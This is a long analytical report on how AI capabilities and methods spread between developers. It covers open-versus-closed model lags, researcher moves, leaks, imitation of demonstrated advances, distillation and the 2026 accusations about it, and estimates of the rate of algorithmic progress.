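| Epoch AI | October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3.5 months (reported as about 3) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | 2026 | Best open models | General | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
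| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

For its 2025 figure, Epoch AI took each level of the index and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach it. It treated an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores wasn't statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2 therefore counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The 90% interval for the average lag runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a lot, and for a while in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

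In the 2026 study, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from January 1 to May 28 and looked for the most recent date when the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to have a strictly higher score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so on those scores it was at least five months behind. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the two studies used different procedures and four months lies well within the earlier study's interval.

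AISI's cybersecurity figure combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

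By October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had passed GPT-5.4, a closed model from March, but not GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview, the two closed models behind that spring's jump. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The longer lag in October doesn't show that open models had fallen further behind since July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and models.

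### Public tests and private ones

The choice of tests can affect the estimated lag more than the choice of method. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a public set of competition maths problems, but scored 44% to Opus's 60% on CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI's figure is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results.

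*how far behind are open models* found the same pattern across many developers. For each test, it recorded when a closed model and then an open one first passed each of several scores. The lag between the two was nearly twice as long on private tests, probably because open developers train more heavily for the public ones. Private tests could also slightly exaggerate the lag, since evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose setups can make a model perform worse.

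That analysis also found that the gap had been growing since January 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, finding that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. But it measured the time needed to match the first important closed model of an era, which may no longer be the best by the time an open model matches it. Open models can therefore match that first model sooner while falling further behind the frontier. For example, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 four days before K2.6 came out.

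Kimi K3 shows why one ranking is not enough to judge a model. When Moonshot launched it in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cybersecurity.

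### Why a capability lag is not a knowledge lag

A developer can know everything the leader knows and still trail it for lack of compute. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a follower learns every method on the same day as the leader but always has a tenth of the leader's training compute. The follower's models will be a year behind the leader's.

Distillation can have the opposite effect, because a follower that trains on a leader's outputs can match some of its abilities without learning how the leader produced them. Kimi K2.5 may be an example. Moonshot released it in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, it scored 148.2, close to GPT-5's 150.0, and was trained with about 5.8×10^24 FLOP, roughly an eleventh of GPT-5's compute. If compute requirements halve every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, six months of progress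 would explain a factor of about 1.7. Distillation, training for public tests or Moonshot's own methods could explain the remaining factor of nearly 7. Part of it could also be error, since Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

Unreleased models complicate the comparison further. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If an open model had matched GPT-4 four months after its release, its developer would have reached that level about 11 months after OpenAI did, minus however long it held back its own model. Epoch AI also notes that closed labs don't always release their best models at all, so its estimates may understate the gap.

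The spread of MLA and GRPO is more direct evidence of how knowledge spreads, but only knowledge that a developer chose to publish. Rivals took from seven months to almost two years to use these methods in major models, so a four-month lag in test scores doesn't mean that a typical method takes four months to spread. Nobody outside the labs knows when, or whether, rivals have found the leaders' unpublished methods.

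### A forecast from 2022

Cottier also expected the top developers to publish less each year, and other developers to react by replicating their models and releasing them openly. He thought this reaction would continue for at least five years, until about the end of 2027, and then more likely than not shrink substantially. The leaders might get too far ahead for anyone to copy them, or the developers that released models openly might decide that doing so had become too dangerous.

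The forecast has held up well so far. He gave a 70% chance that at least one developer willing to spread its work would keep matching the best language models within a year, and all the measured lags are shorter than a year. He didn't foresee which developers would do this, though. The open releases of 2022 came from EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience research collaboration. Today's leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies that also sell access to their models.

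Neither of the endings he described has happened, but both are plausible. A lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests is close to his one-year limit. As for danger, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A developer can't withdraw such a model after releasing it or monitor how people use it. A third possibility is that companies stop releasing their best models because they would rather sell them.

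### Who still releases openly

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have continued to release their main models. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Guangming Online, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled the full Kimi K3 system on July 27, 2026, 11 days after launching it. In November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online describes as the largest open model in the world. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, followed by GLM-5.3.

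Meta, by contrast, has moved away from open weights. It published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, released a year later, as available only through an API, a connection to the company's own servers. Meta had been the best-funded American developer that released the weights of its top models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind release open-weight models, but these are well below their best. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on the index, and two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150.0.

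Alibaba's policy is harder to classify. It published many Qwen models but kept some of the strongest closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in spring 2026. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, on August 3, 2026, and promised to publish the weights the following week. Publishing them would reverse its move towards closed releases. Open models remain important to its business. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) cites Hugging Face figures showing that developers downloaded Qwen models 3 billion times in the six months to mid-August, compared with 227 million times for Meta's.

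The Chinese government could also change the release policy for all of these companies. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi called for security and control in the same speech, and argues that China has not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

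### If the rest stopped

If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped releasing model weights tomorrow, people could keep using the weights they had already downloaded. The harm would grow gradually as those models fell further behind new ones.

How much knowledge the field lost would depend on what the companies stopped publishing. Anyone who examined V2's weights and the code needed to run them could have worked out MLA, even without a report. GRPO leaves no such trace in a finished model, so rivals needed the paper. A company that stopped releasing weights but kept writing detailed papers could still spread methods like GRPO, while one that released weights without a report, as Meta did with Llama 4, would mostly reveal its architecture. Releasing only weights may do less for algorithmic progress than publishing only papers, even though it looks more open to users.

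Open-weight developers would probably lose the most, because they learn from each other. Each would have only its own discoveries and any of the others' that it could rediscover. Academics would suffer too, since experiments like DAPO need a strong model whose weights researchers can change.

The closed leaders would also lose something. They can read every DeepSeek report without having to share anything in return, although they rarely disclose which outside methods they use. But they have far more compute for finding substitutes, so their progress would probably slow less than the median developer's.

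## Staff moves, leaks and imitation

Methods that a company never publishes can still reach its rivals. Researchers change jobs, insiders talk to journalists, and competitors who see a new kind of product work out how to build one. Some competitors train their own models on the outputs of the company's models. A researcher who changes jobs can bring the method itself, whereas a model's outputs pass on its abilities without revealing how its developer produced them.

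### Researchers who change jobs

A group that included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Arthur Mensch, a main author of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, founded Mistral in April 2023 with two researchers from Meta, and the company released its first model five months later. DeepMind and Meta had already published much of what the three Mistral founders had worked on, so their advantage over other startups was probably in large part tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down.

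Data on these moves are scarce. In 2025 the venture-capital firm SignalFire estimated that OpenAI's engineers were about eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. If these estimates are right, Anthropic was learning more from its rivals through hiring than they were learning from it. But the ratios don't reflect how much each person knows, and one person who understands a whole training run may matter more than 20 others.

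Job changes may be the best way for knowledge of failures to spread between labs, because companies rarely publish their failures and a finished model doesn't reveal them. A researcher who has seen ten data filters fail can warn a new employer about all ten in an afternoon.

The law does little to slow staff moves between labs in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. The state has treated almost all non-compete agreements as void since 1872, so an employee can leave one lab and join a rival the next day. Californian courts also reject the argument, accepted in some other states, that a judge should bar people from a new job if they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where courts can enforce non-competes. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff had to wait up to a year before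 joining a competitor. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a researcher who waits a year arrives with methods a third as efficient as the newest ones.

Trade-secret law forbids people from taking confidential files or using specific secrets, but it doesn't cover their general skill. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI revised its complaint and lost again on June 15. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin distinguished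 asking new hires about their past work from encouraging them to steal secrets. She did not allow xAI to amend the complaint again.

xAI has also sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. Li denies wrongdoing, as Konduparty (2026) reports.

A company with better evidence might still struggle to win. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, the litigator Sarah Tishler said that xAI had to show that OpenAI actually received and used the secrets, and that downloaded files alone would not be enough. The same law firm's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains why use is hard to prove. If a salesperson takes a customer list to a competitor, the old employer soon notices the competitor calling its customers. But nobody can tell by inspecting a frontier model which company's training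 method shaped it. Knowledge of failures is even harder to trace, because its only effect is that the rival skips an experiment.

These suits may discourage people from copying files, but they can hardly stop people from using what they remember. A company can protect itself better by telling fewer employees how each part of the training works, or by giving more of the research to AI systems. But telling fewer people makes it harder for the company's own researchers to build on one another's work.

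### Leaks

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size when it released the model in March 2023. That July, the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, two of which handled each token, and that OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens.

The figures are consistent with one another. With about 280 billion parameters in use for each token, training would have taken about 2.2×10^25 FLOP (6 × 280 billion parameters × 13 trillion tokens). SemiAnalysis also reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The chips could have done that much computation running at about a third of their full speed, which is realistic. But this consistency is only weak evidence that the figures are accurate, since somebody could have calculated some of them from the others.

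The total size is better supported than the other details. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz had said that GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, which also comes to almost 1.8 trillion, although he may have had the same source. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, gave about 1.8 trillion as the size of OpenAI's latest model, and Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these figures.

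Even if the account was accurate, it came about 11 months after GPT-4 finished training, and Google had already published mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters in 2021. Rivals therefore learned mainly that OpenAI had relied on a known design for its best model, and little about how it had filtered its data. The account was probably more useful to people trying to measure algorithmic progress than to rivals.

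A vague leak can be more useful than a detailed one if it comes early. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI saw a possible breakthrough in a project called Q*, which could solve school-level maths problems. In July 2024, it reported that the company was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September, so a rival that believed the first report had about ten months' warning. But the reports gave almost no details of the method, and a company that acted on every such rumour would waste a lot of compute.

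The most informative leaks may never become public. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from employees' discussions, but hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its employees about the breach but not the public. Anyone who steals a valuable training method also has good reason to keep quiet about it, so nobody can estimate how much knowledge spreads through theft.

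### Imitation after a demonstration

A lab that sees a rival's approach work learns which experiments are worth continuing. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that a new approach can work at all. If it can, each serious attempt has a 30% chance of finding the right settings. After three failures, the lab should put the chance that the approach works at about 4%, and the chance that a fourth attempt succeeds at about 1%. Giving up would be sensible. But if a competitor has already shown that the approach works, the fourth attempt still has a 30% chance of succeeding.

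Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister had shown it was possible. It gives two examples from AI:

| | AlphaFold 2 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| First shown | November 30, 2020 | September 12, 2024 |
| What rivals could learn | An outline of the design | That the company used reinforcement learning to train the model's written reasoning; a few full examples of that reasoning |
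| What stayed private | The exact architecture, loss functions and training techniques | The training data, rewards and algorithm; most of the raw reasoning |
| Imitation | RoseTTAFold, July 15, 2021 | DeepSeek-R1, January 20, 2025 |
| Time taken | About seven months | About four months |

DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, a contest for predicting protein shapes. The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew that AlphaFold 2 went directly from the sequences of related proteins to a three-dimensional structure, used attention, and had a component that accounted for how shapes rotate. They published their system on the same day that DeepMind published the remaining details.

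RoseTTAFold didn't fully catch up. It scored 80.3%, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, on a measure of how closely the predicted shapes match the real ones. Its developers were also unusually well prepared, because they came from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had worked on the problem for decades and finished second at CASP14.

Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 (1.4×10^21 FLOP versus 3×10^21). The RoseTTAFold estimate implies that each of its 64 V100 chips had a top speed of about 30 trillion operations per second. But the V100 also has circuits for matrix multiplication that are about four times as fast. If the team used those well, RoseTTAFold may have taken more compute than AlphaFold 2.

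Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI had disclosed that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and more computing time for each answer, but not how it set up the training. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on November 20, ten weeks after o1's preview. Alibaba followed that month and Google in December. DeepSeek reported that its finished model, R1, scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the December version of o1.

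DeepSeek had a head start because it had published GRPO seven months before o1 came out. R1 therefore doesn't show that a lab with no relevant experience can get from a demonstration to a finished model in four months.

Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4×10^24 FLOP and o1's at a speculative 4×10^25. Most of R1's total went into training V3, the model it started from, so the tenfold gap isn't evidence that DeepSeek found a reasoning method ten times as efficient as o1's.

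Release dates can also make imitation look slower than it was. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's basic result about two weeks after OpenAI announced the model. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out more than five months after the announcement. If the rumour is true, the knowledge spread months before that release. In the earlier example, where half of all steps depend on a rival and each takes 12 months of work, cutting the lag from four months to two weeks would reduce the loss in the rate of progress from 14% to about 2%.

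But this works only for advances that outsiders can see. Anyone who tried o1 could tell that it did something new. If Alder, the imaginary developer, used its data filter to train a slightly better model, its rivals couldn't tell whether the improvement came from data, architecture or extra compute, so they wouldn't know which to investigate. Demonstrations probably do much more to spread new kinds of model than to spread the many small efficiency gains that add up to a large multiplier.

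### Distillation

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probability that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Most people now use the word for ordinary training on text written by a stronger model, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. If the teacher writes a solution to a maths problem, training adjusts the student's parameters to make each token of that solution more likely. After enough examples, the student starts to solve new problems in a similar way.

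The solutions don't reveal how the teacher's developer filtered data, designed rewards or chose between architectures. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes a partial exception. If a teacher's outputs repeat parts of its training data, a student trained on those outputs gets some of that data.

A model can learn far more from another model's reasoning than from its answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on outputs from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training on questions and answers alone raised its score on the GSM8K maths problems from 0.8% to 3.4%, while training on the commercial models' reasoning raised it to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH test, it scored 11% after training on questions and answers, and the reasoning added at most about five percentage points.

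The GSM8K result is less impressive given that Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scores about 78%. Training on the commercial models' outputs seems mostly to have helped the student use an ability it nearly had already. *The Distillation Game* also found that summaries of a teacher's reasoning helped the student, though less than the full reasoning did. Showing customers only a summary therefore makes distillation less effective but does not prevent it.

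### How much compute it saves

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and Epoch AI uses the results as evidence of how much compute distillation saves. On MATH, a distilled model needed several orders of magnitude less pre-training compute than an ordinary model with the same score. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, it needed several times less. The difference suggests that the saving on one test is a poor guide to the saving across all of a model's abilities.

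DeepSeek reports that it trained these students on 800,000 examples of written text, although Epoch AI describes them as learning from R1's full probabilities. A rival that can see only a model's text could therefore use DeepSeek's method. The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 18 trillion that Alibaba had used to pre-train the Qwen2.5 models. Distillation thus took very little compute, but it depended on a student that somebody had already trained using far more.

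Smaller students also kept less of what R1 could do:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

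Some much larger estimates count only the last stage of training. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 slightly outscored Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on AIME, and that Qwen3-235B took nearly 60,000 times as much compute to train. But the distilled model started from Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens, using about 1.7×10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters per token, so training it on the same number of tokens would have taken about 4.8×10^24 FLOP. The ratio is less than 3 when the distilled model's pre-training is included, even without R1's own compute.

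Among more careful comparisons, *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that distilling small models from the developer's own 8-billion-parameter model took 2 to 10 times less compute than training similar models in the usual way. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, but a company that distilled a rival's model would not have to do that training.

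Epoch AI also cites two rough pieces of evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, a fully open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini plausibly has several times fewer parameters. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can save several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably less than tenfold.

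Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks, especially recalling facts. And distillation can't replace all of the reinforcement learning behind a good reasoning model, because such a model has to learn from its own trial and error. A company that copies outputs still needs to build the software for that training and pay for the compute.

### The accusations of 2026

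In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said they targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

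Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is right, outputs can reach a rival faster than any other kind of knowledge.

Judging by volume, the campaigns seem to have mattered much more to some companies than to others. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, a guess Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. DeepSeek's total is less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. DeepSeek reportedly used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and those grades might be more useful per token than solutions to copy. Even so, 150,000 exchanges can't account for much of a frontier model's capabilities.

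Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted a Chinese expert who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress. At the time of their report, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

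In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 was released to the public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Other AI researchers objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's outputs (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

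Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5's outputs. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on a few billion tokens within days. Moonshot could also have used outputs from older models.

In September, several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

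Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to know who used Claude, but it is harder for the company to judge how much the outputs improved a rival's model. Its support for export controls also gives it a reason to think the effect was large. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's measure how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole.

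Stopping all distillation from closed models might change little in the long run. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for big technology companies with plenty of their own data. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so developers need outputs from Claude or GPT less.

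### Why copying leaves a gap

Copying can remove a leader's advantage in methods but not its advantage in compute. Suppose a leader has 10 times as much training compute as a follower, and its methods have an efficiency multiplier of 6 while the follower's have one of 2. The leader then has 30 times as much effective compute. If the follower learns all of the leader's methods, the gap shrinks to 10 times. If distillation then cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of 4, the gap shrinks to 2.5 times.

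Epoch AI takes roughly this view. It expects distillation to shrink a tenfold gap severalfold but probably not to close it, and thinks replicating methods helps even less. Leaders keep improving while followers test and retrain. Leaders can also refuse to sell access to their best models, which would leave followers to distil from weaker ones. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a follower catching up, especially after another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

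Distillation speeds up field-wide algorithmic progress less than these figures suggest. It can quickly raise the median developer's performance, but it adds nothing to the field's shared stock of methods, because the student model's developer hasn't learned how to build the teacher model. It helps discovery only if followers use the compute they save for their own experiments.

Knowledge also flows towards the leaders. Epoch AI notes that some researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, but many others leave universities for companies with far more compute. Several of the richest labs are clustered in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people can easily exchange ideas and change jobs. American developers also learn from Chinese models. For example, Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's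 Open-Model Paradox*.

A researcher who moves from a poorer lab to a leading one can test ideas at a scale the old employer could not afford. The move may widen the leader's advantage, but it can also turn an untested idea into a working method that the rest of the field might eventually learn.

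## Whether the measured rate has changed since 2020

No public estimate shows that algorithmic progress has slowed since 2020, and AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024. This is some evidence that secrecy is not badly slowing the whole field. But the estimates are too imprecise to detect a moderate slowdown, and research spending has grown so much that progress could have sped up even if secrecy was holding it back.

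### The record up to 2023

Ho and colleagues provide the usual baseline. They collected over 400 language models that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. For 231 of the models they knew the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. They then fitted a scaling law in which the loss also falls with time:

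L = K₁ · N^(−α) · e^(−pt) + K₂ · D^(−β) · e^(−qt)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. The constants p and q are the rates at which better methods shrink each part of the loss. Effective compute grows at a rate of p/α + q/β a year, even if nobody uses more actual compute.

In their preferred version of the equation, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grows about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. They tried about 90 versions, and the ten best together gave a similar estimate with an even wider interval.

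They also tested whether the rate had changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was slightly faster after every cutoff, though the difference was large only for 2017. The 2020 cutoff is the most relevant to secrecy, but the data end in 2023, so they mostly cover years when companies still published work like Chinchilla. Ho and colleagues also warn that the test could miss weaker effects. If secrecy had made progress 25% slower, the halving time would have risen from 8.4 to 11.2 months, which is well within their interval.

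### Newer estimates of efficiency

Later studies give annual rates from about 2 to 5, but they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a fixed loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Combined multiplier of known methods at the compute of notable models | 2.1-fold |
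| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute needed for a fixed level of general capability | About 5-fold in one direct check |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale using their scores on many tests. Its direct check uses models that matched an earlier level of capability with less compute than any model before them. The fivefold figure comes from only 12 models. It isn't evidence that progress has sped up since the period Ho and colleagues studied, because test scores also reflect fine-tuning and other work done after the main training run, which their estimate leaves out. Picking the most efficient models may also favour developers that distilled a stronger model. Mertens and colleagues' shared-progress multiplier of 7.5 works out to roughly 3.5-fold a year, which falls between the other estimates.

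*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools Ho and colleagues' estimate with three others. One is from image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed score halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Estimates based on the cost of running models give a similar rate after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. However, according to the paper, one of these estimates covers only two tests and a small number of open models over a short period.

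Even a precise estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress might not measure the rate of discovery. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of its total efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to methods that save more compute in larger models. It suggests that the measured rate may depend more on the growth of compute than on new inventions. The total gain it estimates rises from about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP to about 3,360-fold at 1.3×10^22 FLOP. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as the paper assumes, the same methods would become about 1.7 times as efficient each year without any new discoveries. Secrecy could slow discovery considerably before it had much effect on such a trend.

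### Faster growth in capability

Measures of capability are more up to date, but they reflect both better methods and more compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four: Epoch's own general index, the ECI; the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models; a measure combining several mathematics tests; and results from WeirdML, a set of coding tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

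The researchers fitted eight types of curve to the earlier data and checked which best predicted the following six months. For the first three measures, a pair of straight lines worked best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The first three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to use, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

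*METR Time Horizons* finds that the length of tasks that models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. Developers began with little reinforcement learning, so for a while they could increase it much faster than their total compute. Some of the acceleration may therefore be a temporary benefit of moving compute to a better use.

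The acceleration counts somewhat against the claim that secrecy has badly damaged the field, because it began after the leading companies had started withholding their methods. OpenAI released the first reasoning model without explaining how it had trained it. But the capability data can't show whether progress would have been faster with more openness. Epoch AI's series for its general index starts in March 2022, so it can't be used for a comparison with the years before 2020.

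### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The most detailed recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear goals and answers about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

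The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

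*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guesses AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that an index of this kind rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year, so that its effective compute grew 15-fold. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow by 15^1.9, or about 170-fold, a year. If training compute still grew fivefold, efficiency would have to grow about 34-fold.

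That is far above any published estimate for training methods. Some of the improvement may come from letting models use more compute on each answer, or from training them on tasks like those in the index. The relationship with compute may also no longer hold. If the index were rising only 1.1 times as fast, the same calculation would give an improvement of about fourfold. Moderate uncertainty about how fast capability is rising therefore makes the estimate of algorithmic progress extremely uncertain.

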